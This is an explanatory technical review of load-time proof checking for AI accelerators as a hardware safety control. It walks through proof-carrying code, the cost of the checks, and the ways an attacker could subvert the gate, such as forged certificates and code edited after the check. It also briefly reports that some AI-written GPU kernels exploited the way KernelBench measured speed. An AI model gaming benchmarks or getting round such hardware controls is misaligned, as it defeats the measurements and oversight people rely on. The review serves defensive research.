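# Checking safety proofs once, when a program is loaded, to keep the overhead on AI accelerators small

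## The proposal to check programs before accelerators run them

An AI accelerator is a processor that carries out the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of them. To improve safety, some researchers have proposed that accelerators should run only programs that come with a machine-checkable mathematical proof that they obey a stated rule. The overhead would depend mostly on when the checking happens. Testing the rule at every operation would slow the hardware for as long as the program ran. Checking the proof once, before the program first ran, would take the same amount of time whether the program then ran for a minute or for three months.

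### GPU kernels, launches and certificates

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, each of which does something like one matrix multiplication. The core of an operating system is also called a kernel, so "GPU kernel" is clearer. An ordinary processor, the host, starts a GPU kernel by putting a request in the GPU's queue. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a request that specifies the GPU kernel, its arguments and the number of threads, which are copies of the program that run side by side on different pieces of the data. A launch is one execution of a GPU kernel with given inputs and sizes. A job is a whole workload, such as a training run, and takes a great many launches on one or more accelerators.

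Mai and colleagues use the example of a very small GPU kernel that fills a buffer (a stretch of memory) with a single value. The host passes the kernel the buffer's starting address, the number *n* of elements to fill, and the value. Each thread works out its number *t* from its position among the others. If *t* < *n*, the thread writes the value into element *t*; otherwise it does nothing.

A safety policy is a formal statement of what a program must never do or must always satisfy. Here the policy could be that no thread writes outside the buffer. If the buffer has room for *m* elements, every thread that writes must have 0 ≤ *t* < *m*. The code guarantees only that *t* < *n*. If the host passes *n* = 1,000 for a buffer of 800 elements, the GPU kernel will run as written and overwrite 200 elements' worth of memory outside the buffer. A proof about the code therefore has to assume that *n*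 ≤ *m*. This is a precondition, meaning a fact about inputs or launch settings that a proof assumes and something else must ensure.

A certificate is a machine-checkable proof, shipped with a program, that the program meets the safety policy. The certificate for the filling kernel would be short. Thread numbers are never negative, a thread writes only if *t* < *n*, and *n* ≤ *m* by the precondition, so every write lands inside the buffer. A proof checker is a small trusted program that checks each step and accepts or rejects the certificate. It rejects any certificate with a false step, regardless of who wrote it or why. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to guarantee that the program is safe. It includes the proof checker, the wording of the policy, the mathematical description of what each GPU instruction does, and whatever enforces the preconditions.

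### Before loading, at launch, during execution

Honeycomb, a working security system for an AMD graphics card, enforces rules at three points. Before a GPU kernel runs, a program that Mai and colleagues call the validator reads its binary code and works out which addresses each memory instruction can reach. In the filling example, the validator ignores the test *t* < *n* and assumes that all 32,768 threads write 4 bytes each, or 131,072 bytes in all. At each launch, a monitor checks the actual arguments against the preconditions. In this example, the buffer must start far enough below the top of the application's own memory region for those 131,072 bytes to fit. During execution, extra instructions inside the GPU kernel test the addresses that could not be bounded beforehand. These usually come from accesses of the form a[b[i]], where the program reads a position from one table and uses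 it to index another, so the address depends on the data and can't be determined from the code alone.

Honeycomb's rule is looser than one that confines each write to its buffer, because it accepts writes that overshoot the buffer but stay in the application's own region. This is enough for Honeycomb's purpose, which is to let applications that distrust each other share a GPU.

A load-time check runs once per program, a check at launch runs every time the host starts a GPU kernel, and a check during execution runs at every guarded access in every thread. Mai and colleagues give this as a reason for their design, since checking at load time moves work off the paths that limit performance. El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, reports the overhead of launch checks on a small matrix-multiplication accelerator built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the designer can reconfigure. A hardware gate blocks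 every start until it has verified a cryptographic seal on the complete request, which adds about ten microseconds per start. One pass of the language model in the experiment takes 210 starts, so the gate adds roughly two milliseconds to every pass.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's gate

The proposal that GPUs should refuse to run unproved code comes from *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research. They start from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, and add hardware that enforces it. A compliant GPU "should be unable to run anything but" code with a proof that it meets the GPU's specifications. Under their proposal, the law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build it this way. They compare this to drug approval, but with automatic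 enforcement.

The proposal assumes the adversary is an AI more capable than any human hacker, or a person who controls one. Humans therefore write the specification, with AI help, while AI may write the program and the proof but never the proof checker. AI may write the proof because no AI, however capable, can prove a false statement.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect checking a proof to take little computation because it is much easier than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. With two choices at each of a hundred steps, there are about 10^30 candidates, but checking a given proof means reading only a hundred steps. As evidence, they point to Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. Its verifier is about 300 lines of Python, can check any proof in standard set theory, and runs in linear time, so a proof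 twice as long takes about twice as long to check. They say these checks would not slow computers down, because the operating system could remember which proofs it had already checked and verify each program only on first use.

Checking a proof is indeed easier than finding one, and a small checker is very valuable. Mai and colleagues kept Z3, a widely used automatic prover, out of Honeycomb's trusted base partly because it has some 525,000 lines of code. But the checking time is linear in the length of the proof, and nothing in the argument limits that length. A proof about thousands of threads that share memory may be far longer than the GPU kernel it describes. The 300 lines also leave out a description of GPU instructions, which has to be right as well. Tegmark and Omohundro give no timings for any GPU program, so their "no" is a reasonable expectation that has not yet been tested by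 measurement.

Checking once at load time also covers only part of the proposal. It allows proofs to be checked in advance or in real time, while actions are occurring, but remembering old verdicts helps only with advance checks. Several of the proposed applications need real-time checks because they depend on information that isn't in the program's code. A program with an expiry date has to consult a clock, and a GPU that stops unless it receives a steady supply of cryptographic tokens has to keep checking for the next one.

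A certificate shows only that a program follows a particular policy. Tegmark and Omohundro grant that nobody can yet write "don't harm humans" as a formal specification, and argue for starting with rules that are easy to state, such as that no one gets into a computer without valid credentials. The buffer rule is also easy to state, since it is one inequality, but its guarantee is limited. A proof that a matrix multiplication stays inside its buffers holds for any numbers in the matrices, including the weights of a dangerous model. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed systems will mostly not be neural networks, because networks look too messy to verify, and that AI will instead help turn what networks have learned into ordinary code. Their larger promises about the behaviour of AI systems depend on that expectation, but load-time checking of GPU kernels does not.

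### How much overhead counts as small

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a tamper-resistant monitoring processor for accelerators. One design goal is that it should not significantly burden the developers of AI models. A footnote gives a rough guess at what "significantly" might mean: a cost increase of 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% if there is high-level buy-in. The paper does not derive these figures, but they are still a usable yardstick. In these estimates, the acceptable cost of a safety measure depends heavily on who wants it.

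Later estimates are often given as lost throughput rather than added cost. If an accelerator loses a fraction *x* of its speed, the same job needs 1/(1 − *x*) times as much machine time. The percentage loss in throughput and the percentage increase in cost are nearly equal when small, but at the top of the scale, a 20% cost increase corresponds to a throughput loss of about 17%. On a ninety-day training run, 1% is about 22 hours of the whole cluster's time, and 5% is four and a half days.

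Petrie and Aarne want to keep several burdens small, including extra hardware, power use, delays in the links between accelerators, false alarms and disruption to developers' work. In a scheme like theirs, the load-time proof check would be one of many sources of overhead, so it could account for only part of the acceptable total.

### What exists and what does not

Honeycomb comes closest to the proposal on a real GPU. It launches only GPU kernels that have passed its validator. Mai and colleagues ran 23 applications on it and measured an overhead of about 2% on the language models BERT and NanoGPT, which is already the top of the typical range. Inference with BERT needed no added runtime checks inside the GPU kernels, so its overhead must come from other parts of the system. Honeycomb doesn't use certificates. The validator does its own analysis, which is kept simple so that the trusted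 base stays small. Where the analysis falls short, the developer has to rewrite the GPU kernel or add runtime checks.

Two newer systems check programs at load time. Both use eBPF, a restricted format that Linux accepts only after a verifier has analysed the program. *gpu_ext* (2025) checks small programs that adjust how the system manages a GPU, some of which run on the GPU itself. *NCCLbpf* (2026) checks programs that run on the host and choose how GPUs exchange data. The verifier rejects such a program if it looks something up in a table without testing for a missing entry. In both systems the verifier checks only these helper programs, not the GPU kernels that do the training.

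Among hardware work from 2026, El-Hadedy's gate comes closest to this proposal. In tests it released all 21,000 approved starts and none of 14,700 altered or repeated ones. The gate verifies a separate authority's approval, so it would let through a request that the authority had sealed with the wrong buffer size. A proof checker could in principle replace the authority, but El-Hadedy did not build one.

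Tools for proving things about GPU kernels have advanced quickly, and three appeared in November 2026 alone. In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) have AI agents prove that a GPU kernel computes the same function as a reference program. The agents write the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They verified nine of ten GPU kernels adapted from widely used open-source software. The tenth had a data race, meaning that one thread could read a memory cell while another was writing it. Each success yields a certificate that others can re-check without LARK. Such a certificate would not settle the running example, because memory in LARK's model is unbounded and the theorem therefore does not cover writes outside the buffer. Zhang and colleagues state that they do not guarantee safety against such writes.

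*KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, does address that rule. A language model wrote annotations, and a verifier then checked for memory errors and races. One case shows that even "outside its buffer" needs care. A GPU kernel loads eight numbers at a time from a list that may, in some launches, hold only one. The load then reads seven numbers past the end of the list, and if the list sits inside a larger allocation, ordinary memory checkers miss the error. Across 740 implementations of benchmark tasks, the study established safety for 11.4% and reported potential bugs in 78.6%. A GPU that ran only programs this verifier approved would have rejected nearly nine in ten of them as written. Some of the reported bugs may occur only with arguments that no real host would pass, and a stricter precondition would resolve those without new code. When AI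 agents optimised the code with the verifier in the loop, all 77 attempts produced a verified GPU kernel and kept 99% of the speedup.

*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) verified 105 of 189 configurations of modern GPU kernels, in a median of 14.9 seconds each. A configuration fixes the data sizes and launch settings, so a verdict no longer applies if the sizes change.

None of these systems makes an accelerator refuse a program that lacks a certificate. That feature is still at the design stage. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the same family of hardware that Petrie and Aarne describe, Davidad sketches a secure processor that would block any code the compliance policies had not checked and approved, and acknowledges that some of the component problems are unsolved. For a job spread over a cluster, Davidad suggests either attaching to each piece of data a record of the computations that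 produced it, or verifying the whole computation beforehand and having each accelerator confirm that its share is part of it.

An estimate of what such a gate would cost has to answer these questions:

- How long is a certificate for a real GPU kernel, or for a whole training job, and how long does the proof checker take to read it?
- How often must the check run: once per program, or again for every new size and launch setting?
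- Which preconditions remain for each launch, like *n* ≤ *m* for the filling kernel, and what does it cost to test them there?
- Can thousands of accelerators rely on one verdict, and what stops someone from forging the record of it?
- Which rules depend on data, on the time or on other machines, so that something has to watch the program while it runs, and how much throughput does the watching take?
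- Does the total stay under 1–2%, or does it need a regulator's backing at 5%, or a government's at 20%?

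## How a loader checks a program against its certificate

Necula developed proof-carrying code with Peter Lee so that operating systems could run small programs from untrusted users. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried it on packet filters, which select the network traffic an application needs. Checking each proof once, in one to three milliseconds, let them remove all run-time checks. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, then described the method for programs with loops and proved it sound.

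The producer supplies the program and may be anyone, including an attacker or an AI. The loader is the software that puts the program into memory and makes it ready to run. Necula and Lee's loader was part of an operating system. In the proposals for accelerators, the loader would run on the accelerator or on a secure processor beside it.

### From policy to execution

The loader's designer starts by publishing a safety policy, which has three parts:

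- a procedure that turns any program into a formula, the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the program is safe
- the rules of reasoning that a proof may use
- the precondition that the program may rely on when it starts

The producer compiles the program into machine code, runs the published procedure on it to get the verification condition, and looks for a proof of that condition. It can use any method to find the proof, which it then ships with the code as the certificate.

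The loader then recomputes the verification condition itself from the machine code and checks that the certificate is a valid proof of exactly that formula. If it is, the loader can run the code any number of times without further checks.

Necula and Lee explain why the later checks are unnecessary by describing an imaginary processor. It works like the real one, except that it tests every address before reading or writing there and gets stuck if a test fails. A program is safe if it never gets stuck on this machine. The certificate proves that every test would succeed for every input that the precondition allows, so the real processor can skip the tests and still behave the same way.

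### A GPU kernel and its proof

The filling kernel from the previous section makes a small example. Call the buffer *out*, the fill value *v* and the thread's number *i*. As before, the buffer has room for *m* elements, here of 4 bytes each, and no thread may write outside it. Let writable(*x*) mean that a thread may write 4 bytes at address *x*. The precondition consists of three facts:

- *i* ≥ 0
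- *n* ≤ *m*
- writable(*out* + 4*j*) holds for every whole number *j* with 0 ≤ *j* < *m*

No rule can be used to prove that any other address is writable. The loader computes what must be true just before each of the program's four lines, starting from the last.

| Line | Instruction | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | if *i* ≥ *n*, go to line 4 | if *i* < *n*, then writable(*out* + 4*i*) |
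| 2 | *a* := *out* + 4*i* | writable(*out* + 4*i*) |
| 3 | store *v* at address *a* | writable(*a*) |
| 4 | stop | nothing |

Stopping is always safe, so line 4 adds no requirement. Line 3 writes to *a*, so *a* must be writable. Line 2 sets *a* to *out* + 4*i*, so the loader substitutes that expression for *a* in the requirement. Line 1 skips the write unless *i* < *n*, so the requirement applies only in that case. The verification condition for the GPU kernel is that, for all values of *out*, *m*, *n*, *v* and *i*, if the precondition is true and *i* < *n*, then writable(*out* + 4*i*) holds.

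The certificate has to prove this formula, and six steps are enough:

1. *i* < *n*, from the test in line 1.
2. *n* ≤ *m*, from the precondition.
3. *i* < *m*, from steps 1 and 2.
4. *i* ≥ 0, from the precondition.
5. writable(*out* + 4*j*) whenever 0 ≤ *j* < *m*, from the precondition.
6. writable(*out* + 4*i*), from step 5 with *j* = *i*, which steps 3 and 4 permit.

The proof checker confirms each step in turn without searching. Since *i* can be any thread number, the same six steps cover a launch with ten threads or ten million.

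The example treats addresses as ordinary whole numbers. Real processors drop any bits that overflow a register, so Necula and Lee's rules reduce every sum modulo 2^64. Under those rules, even *x* + 8 − 8 = *x* holds only if *x* is a valid 64-bit value. A real certificate for the filling kernel would need a few more steps to handle such conditions.

If line 2 is changed to *a* := *out* + 4(*i* + 1), each thread writes one element further along. The loader computes a new verification condition, which ends in writable(*out* + 4(*i* + 1)). The old certificate proves a different formula, so the loader rejects it. A producer who tries to repair the proof will get stuck at step 6, because setting *j* = *i* + 1 in step 5 requires *i* + 1 < *m*, but steps 1 and 2 give only *i* + 1 ≤ *m*. With *n* = *m* = 800, thread 799 writes to element 800, but the last element of the buffer is element 799. The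 formula is false for those values, so no prover can find a proof.

The producer could make this version provable by adding a test to the GPU kernel, so that a thread writes only if *i* + 1 < *m*. The host would have to pass *m* as an argument. The verification condition would then include the test as an assumption. Necula and Lee point out that producers can always add such tests when a proof is hard to find, although their packet filters never needed any. The same kind of test works for data-dependent accesses such as a[b[i]]. So "no further checks" means that the loader adds none, though the program may contain its own.

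The producer must supply more information for a loop, because the loader cannot keep following it forever. Suppose a single thread filled the buffer by counting *k* up from 0 and writing out[*k*] while *k* < *n*. The producer would attach an invariant, a statement that holds whenever execution reaches the top of the loop. Here *k* ≥ 0 is enough, along with the precondition's facts about the buffer, which the loop never changes. The loader requires a proof that the invariant holds on entry and that, if it holds before a pass, it holds afterwards, as in a proof by induction. If the loop wrote to out[*k* + 1] instead, the producer might declare the invariant *k* + 1 < *m*, which would make the write safe. But the certificate would then have to prove that *k* + 2 < *m*, so that the invariant still held after *k* increased by 1, and that doesn't follow.

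Policies can cover more than memory. In a textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (2005) gives the example of a rule that a program may not send data over the network after it has read a local file. The loader's procedure keeps a symbolic record of past calls as it goes through the code, and at each "send" it adds the requirement that no "read" came earlier. Necula argues that proof-carrying code could in principle enforce any policy that an interpreter could enforce by checking as it runs. The producer would have to either prove in advance that no check would fail or build the checks into the program.

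### Why the producer needs no trust

An attacker can change the code, the certificate or both, and Necula and Lee consider each case. In the filling kernel, changing *i* to *i* + 1 alters the verification condition, so the certificate no longer proves it. Changing the certificate either makes a proof step invalid or leaves a proof of some other formula. If an attacker changes both and the new certificate is a valid proof of the new verification condition, the new program is also safe.

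The loader can accept a program that has been altered. Suppose the attacker edits line 3 so that each thread stores its own number *i* instead of *v*. The verification condition does not include the stored value, so it stays the same, and the loader accepts the altered code with the old certificate. The GPU kernel now fills the buffer with the wrong numbers, but every write still lands inside the buffer, which is all the policy requires. In a training run, a change like this could ruin the model.

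The loader must choose the formula, because a producer who chose it could prove something true but irrelevant. Linux does this in recent extensions to the eBPF verifier, which let a producer supply a certificate where the verifier's own analysis fails. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes how Linux builds a formula stating that execution reaches the doubtful instruction and that the safety check fails there. The certificate must derive a contradiction from this formula. It may contain only one assumption, which the proof checker compares with the formula Linux built.

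LARK, the system in which AI agents write proofs about GPU kernels, follows the same principle. Its fixed definitions produce the theorem from the task before any agent starts work. Zhang and colleagues also have LARK prove that some inputs meet the precondition, because if the precondition could never be true, every program, even an unsafe one, would satisfy "if the precondition holds, the program is safe".

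The proof checker does have to be trusted. Necula and Lee's was about five pages of C. They wrote each proof as an expression in a small typed language, so that checking the proof meant checking its type, and the same code could serve many policies. The checker in one of the Linux extensions had grown to about 5,000 lines, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. For some kinds of proof step, it read the premises but accepted whatever conclusion the producer had written. Cai and colleagues used the bugs to forge certificates and showed that Linux could be made to accept unsafe programs. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is contradictory. Keel is about 6,600 lines of C, and its trusted base still includes the C compiler and the part of Linux that builds the formula. If that part of Linux has a bug, Keel could accept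 a valid proof about the wrong formula.

### From the bytes checked to the bytes run

The loader's verdict applies only to the bytes it read. If those bytes change before the processor executes them, the verdict doesn't cover the code that runs. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. In the filling kernel, an attacker could wait for the loader to accept the original version and then overwrite line 2 in memory with the *i* + 1 version. The loader would have rejected that version, but it would not check the code again.

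Proof-carrying code was designed for an operating system that checks programs to protect itself. An accelerator that runs only proved code may have to enforce that rule against its own owner, who may control the operating system, the host processor and the other devices in the machine. Each of these may be able to write to memory, so preventing changes to a program between the check and its execution is harder here than it was for packet filters.

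The loader can begin by copying the certificate into memory that the producer cannot reach, as Keel does before it reads any steps. Otherwise the producer could change the certificate between readings. The loader must also copy the program this way and run the same copy that it checked.

Necula (2005) counts it as an advantage that a loader can check the final machine code, because then nobody has to trust the compiler. LARK works on the text of GPU kernels in higher-level forms, including PTX, an intermediate language that NVIDIA's software still has to translate into the chip's own instructions. LARK checks that it has read the text correctly by turning its internal version back into text and requiring the result to match the original byte for byte. But a loader that relied on a proof about PTX would also have to trust NVIDIA's translation.

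Nearly all the production GPU kernels that LARK verified had been adapted in ways that changed their meaning in some respect, for example by reading a 64-bit index as 32 bits. Zhang and colleagues list these changes and say that each theorem is about the adapted version. A loader holding the original would therefore need a new certificate, even if the edits were small.

After the check, the memory that holds the code must become read-only, and execution must not be able to jump outside it. The buffer policy provides part of this protection, because if every accepted GPU kernel writes only inside its own buffers, and no buffer overlaps the code, then no GPU kernel can alter another. The policy does not prevent writes from elsewhere. Many devices, such as network cards and disk controllers, can use direct memory access to write to memory without going through the processor.

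*APEX* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2020) discusses how code can change after it has been checked. It concerns remote attestation, in which a device sends an authenticated measurement of its memory to a distant verifier. An earlier design called SMART measured a program and then jumped straight to its first instruction. That left almost no time between check and use, but direct memory access could still change the code while it was running. SMART's designers had assumed devices with direct memory access switched off. APEX runs the program first and measures afterwards, with extra hardware so that the device can prove the run only if nothing interfered with it. APEX was built for microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, so it is no evidence about the cost on an accelerator. It does show that an accurate measurement of a program is weak evidence of what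 ran.

A precondition can also become false after it is tested. Suppose a check confirms that *n* ≤ *m* when the host queues a launch. If the application can still edit the request, it can raise *n* before the GPU reads it. If the application can free the buffer while the launch is waiting, the memory may belong to someone else by the time the threads write to it. Whatever tests the precondition has to test the values that the GPU will use, and keep them fixed until the launch ends.

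Machine-learning software often compiles a new GPU kernel during a run, when it meets a new combination of data sizes. Earlier checks don't cover this kernel, even if the compiler passed one, because a certificate for the compiler shows only that the compiler itself obeys the policy. The kernel needs its own certificate and must stay non-executable until it passes its own load-time check. Necula (1997) suggested that a more expressive logic might allow proofs about code that generates code, which could cover all its output at once, but left this for future work.

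### Signatures, tests and the loader's own analysis

With code signing, the loader checks a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key could have made. This check also happens at load time and adds nothing to the running program. Necula and Lee expected signatures to be faster to check than proofs and much faster to make. But a signature establishes only where the code came from, and someone could sign the *i* + 1 version deliberately or by mistake. A signature would, however, catch the edit that stored *i* instead of *v*, which the certificate let through. Necula (2005) recommends using both, with signatures to establish the code's origin and certificates to check its behaviour.

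Another limitation of certificates is that whoever checks one must hold the code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way around this for companies that want to keep their software secret. An auditing program examines the code in private, and outsiders see only a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, the settings of the audit and the verdicts. The auditing program could also check a proof. A regulator in another country might need this, but an accelerator doesn't, since it must hold any code it runs.

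Testing runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it cannot guarantee how the program behaves on other inputs. The *i* + 1 version never leaves its buffer when *n* = 500 and *m* = 800, so a test with those values would find no policy violation. Zhang and colleagues give a harder case, a matrix multiplication of about 300 lines that lacks one barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for each other. Without it, one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. On a given GPU the reads may always finish first, so the program can pass every test, although PTX does not guarantee that order. LARK's proof attempt failed and identified two threads that access the same memory cell.

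A producer that is trying to pass tests can also exploit flaws in them. Zhang and colleagues report that some AI-written GPU kernels in the KernelBench benchmark appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster than the reference because they exploited the way the benchmark measured them. Leaving out the affected tasks cut the reported overall speedup from 3.13 times to 1.49. A proof checker gives a producer less to exploit, but it has to be free of bugs, as the forged certificates for Linux show.

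A loader can also analyse a program without a certificate, as Honeycomb's validator and Linux's eBPF verifier do. An analysis simple enough to trust will reject some safe programs.

Cai and colleagues give an example with an 800-byte buffer. A program writes a first record of *u* bytes, where *u* may be anything from 0 to 800. It then writes a second record, starting at byte *u*, of at most 800 − *u* bytes, so the second record cannot go past byte 800. The eBPF verifier tracks the range of each number separately, so it can establish only that the start and the length each lie between 0 and 800. It concludes that the write might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program. The certificate takes 33 steps, and the central ones prove that *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. A more powerful analysis could find this fact without a certificate, but it would add complexity and running time to the most sensitive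 part of the operating system. With a certificate, the hard reasoning is done outside that part, and Linux only checks the result. According to Cai and colleagues, certificates of this kind have let Linux accept thousands of safe programs that its verifier had rejected.

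## When one check costs less than many

A load-time check saves time only if the program then runs long enough to make up for the time spent checking. How long that takes depends on the speed of the proof checker, the number of programs in the job, and the overhead of the checks it replaces.

### The cost model

Let *c* be the time to check one certificate, *t* the average time between launches, *T* the length of the job, and *D* the number of distinct GPU kernels in it.

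The job contains *T*/*t* launches. If the accelerator waited for the proof checker before every launch, the checks would take *c* × *T*/*t* in total, a fraction *c*/*t* of the work. A longer job doesn't reduce this fraction, because the number of checks grows in proportion.

If the proof checker runs once for each of a job's *D* GPU kernels and each check takes time *c*, the checks take *D* × *c* in total. For a job of length *T*, they add at most a fraction *D* × *c*/*T* to the running time, and may add less if the accelerator does other work while the checker runs on another processor. Doubling the length of the job with the same kernels halves this fraction.

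Dividing *c*/*t* by *D* × *c*/*T* gives *T*/(*t* × *D*), the average number of launches per GPU kernel. The check time cancels out, so the ratio doesn't depend on how fast the proof checker is. If each GPU kernel runs a million times on average, checking each one once takes a millionth as much time as checking every launch. If a certificate covers only one set of data sizes, each new set counts as another program in *D*, and the average falls.

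Few designers would check a proof at every launch, so it is fairer to compare the load-time check with runtime tests inside the program. If such tests slow the job by a fraction *r*, they add *r* × *T*, and the load-time check adds less time once *T* exceeds the break-even point of *D* × *c*/*r*. For a single GPU kernel, the break-even point is *c*/*r* of running time. With a 60-second check and a 2% slowdown, that is 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes.

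Load-time checking still leaves some work at each launch, because the loader has to recognise an accepted GPU kernel and something has to test its preconditions. If this work takes time *p* and the kernel runs for time *t*, the overhead is *p*/*t*, however many times the kernel is launched. For a kernel that runs in 2 microseconds, *p* would have to stay below 20 nanoseconds to add less than 1%.

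### The packet filters of 1996

Necula and Lee measured a break-even point for their packet filters. They wrote four filters by hand in machine-level code for a workstation with a 175 MHz processor.

| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Size with certificate (bytes) | Check time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 780 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1,070 |
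| 3 | IP packets, or address queries (ARP), between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2,350 |
| 4 | Packets for one application, identified by its port number | 28 | 814 | 1,710 |

The proof was about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee compared these filters with equivalent ones built in three other ways:

- **Interpretation.** The BSD Packet Filter, the ancestor of eBPF, reads a filter one instruction at a time and tests each memory access as it goes.
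- **Software fault isolation.** A tool inserts instructions before memory accesses to keep every address inside a fixed region.
- **A safe language.** The filter's author writes in Modula-3, whose compiler adds a bounds test wherever it cannot tell that an access is safe.

Necula and Lee ran all the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network. The interpreted filters took between 0.78 and 1.92 microseconds per packet, about ten times as long as the proved ones. The proved filters ran about 25% faster than those with software fault isolation, even though the rule for the isolated filters had been relaxed to let them read the whole 2,048-byte block that held a packet. The Modula-3 filters kept some unnecessary tests, partly because the language gave programmers no way to tell the compiler that a packet is always at least 64 bytes long.

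For Filter 4, the 1,710-microsecond check paid for itself after these numbers of packets:

| Rival method | Packets to break even | Time at 1,000 packets a second | Saving per packet (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 1,200 | 1.2 seconds | 1.4 |
| Modula-3 | 10,500 | 10.5 seconds | 0.16 |
| Software fault isolation | 28,000 | 28 seconds | 0.06 |

The network carried about 1,000 packets a second during the recording. The last column is the check time divided by the number of packets. When the rival method is faster, the filter saves less time on each packet and takes longer to make up for the check. Even compared with software fault isolation, a filter that stayed installed for a minute saved at least as much time as its check took.

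The comparison leaves out the time needed to find the proof, which was 5 to 10 seconds per filter when Necula and Lee's own simple prover needed no help. If that time were included, one machine running Filter 4 would have to process roughly 80 to 160 million packets, or one to two days of traffic, before it took less total time than software fault isolation. The producer finds the proof only once, however many machines install the filter, but a program that runs on one machine for an hour might never save that much time.

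A program with a loop was also worth checking. Necula and Lee proved the safety of a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for packet headers, though they had to write the loop invariant by hand. Checking the proof took 3.6 milliseconds, and the routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's standard version.

### The same arithmetic on an accelerator

The next example illustrates the formulas with figures from separate studies and does not measure a real system. Zhang and colleagues timed GPU kernels that LARK had verified, and most took 2 to 11 microseconds on an NVIDIA H100. Cai and colleagues found that Linux checks almost all of its short eBPF certificates in 12 to 13 microseconds. The example uses an assumed time of 12.5 microseconds to check a GPU kernel's certificate. This may be optimistic, since each Linux certificate settles only one doubtful step in a program.

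| Time from one launch to the next | Cost of a check at every launch |
|---|---|
| 2 microseconds | 625% |
| 11 microseconds | 114% |
| 370 microseconds | 3.4% |
| 100 milliseconds (10 launches a second) | 0.01% |

In the top two rows, the check takes longer than the work, so a job made only of such launches would take two to seven times as long as it would without the check. By contrast, checking 1,000 different GPU kernels once each would take 12.5 milliseconds in total.

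The 370-microsecond row is an estimate for a large matrix multiplication in training. Zhang and colleagues used small inputs, and their multiplication of a 64 × 256 matrix by a 256 × 512 one took 2.9 microseconds. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) traces the training of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on eight AMD MI300X accelerators. When the batch is a single text of 4,096 tokens (word fragments), one recurring step multiplies a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 14,336 one. That takes about 480 billion arithmetic operations, which last at least 370 microseconds at the accelerator's peak of 1.3 million billion operations a second. With four texts in the batch, the step would last four times as long, and a check at every launch would add less than 1% to the running time.

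These figures assume that the accelerator waits for each check. But the host can queue launches ahead of time, so a proof checker could work on the next launch while the current one runs. Checking would then not delay the accelerator as long as *c* was less than *t*. With 12.5-microsecond checks and 2-microsecond GPU kernels, a single checker would leave the accelerator idle 84% of the time, and keeping up would take seven checkers. Kurzynski and colleagues found the host processors heavily underused during training, so they may have room for the checkers. A small secure processor beside the accelerator, where flexHEG would put the checking, may have no such spare capacity.

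### How often training launches GPU kernels

The overhead of a check at every launch depends on the launch rate, and published training traces seldom include that rate. At 12.5 microseconds per check, the overhead stays below 1% for fewer than 800 launches a second.

Ten kernel launches a second is almost certainly too low for ordinary training. *FlashMoE* (2025) studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. It reports that existing systems launch up to 550 short GPU kernels in one forward pass, the stage in which the model computes its output. At ten launches a second, that pass would take 55 seconds. If the pass took a tenth of a second, the rate would be 5,500 launches a second and the overhead from the checks would be about 7%.

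*FlashMoE* also reduces the number of launches by replacing those 550 GPU kernels with a single one that runs throughout the pass. This is meant to remove the gaps between launches, which contribute to idle times of up to 90% in the older systems. It would also reduce the checks from 550 per pass to one. But anything the loader tests only at launch, such as a precondition on sizes, would then have to stay true for much longer.

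Kurzynski and colleagues found that the total time in gaps between GPU kernels stayed roughly constant per training step as the batch grew, so its share of the step fell. Checking every launch would probably follow the same pattern, because the model's structure largely determines how many launches a step needs. The relative overhead would be greatest in small experiments and in the part of each step that updates the model's weights, where they found many small GPU kernels.

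There is better evidence that training reuses its GPU programs, called kernels, many times. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2024), whose system *ParallelGPUOS* saves the state of a GPU program while it runs, counted 125,482 active kernels in training GPT-2, apparently counting each launch separately and including memory copies. They also examined all 162 kernels in various PyTorch libraries whose memory use the driver's documentation does not describe. If the GPT-2 workload had used just those 162, each would have run about 775 times on average. The true figure could be higher or lower, since training also uses documented kernels and probably not all of the 162. In a job that lasts for weeks, each kernel would be launched far more times.

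### When each check takes a minute

A proof about a whole GPU kernel could take much longer to check than a Linux certificate. Suppose each check takes 60 seconds. As a rough comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that the parts of a LARK verification that need no AI agent, such as translating the code and compiling the Lean files, mostly take 36 to 157 seconds. Re-checking a finished certificate could be faster or slower.

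A job with 1,000 GPU kernels would then need 60,000 seconds of checking, or about 17 hours if the kernels were checked one at a time. If the cluster sat idle during the checks, that would add 2.3% to a 30-day job, slightly above the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne allow in typical scenarios.

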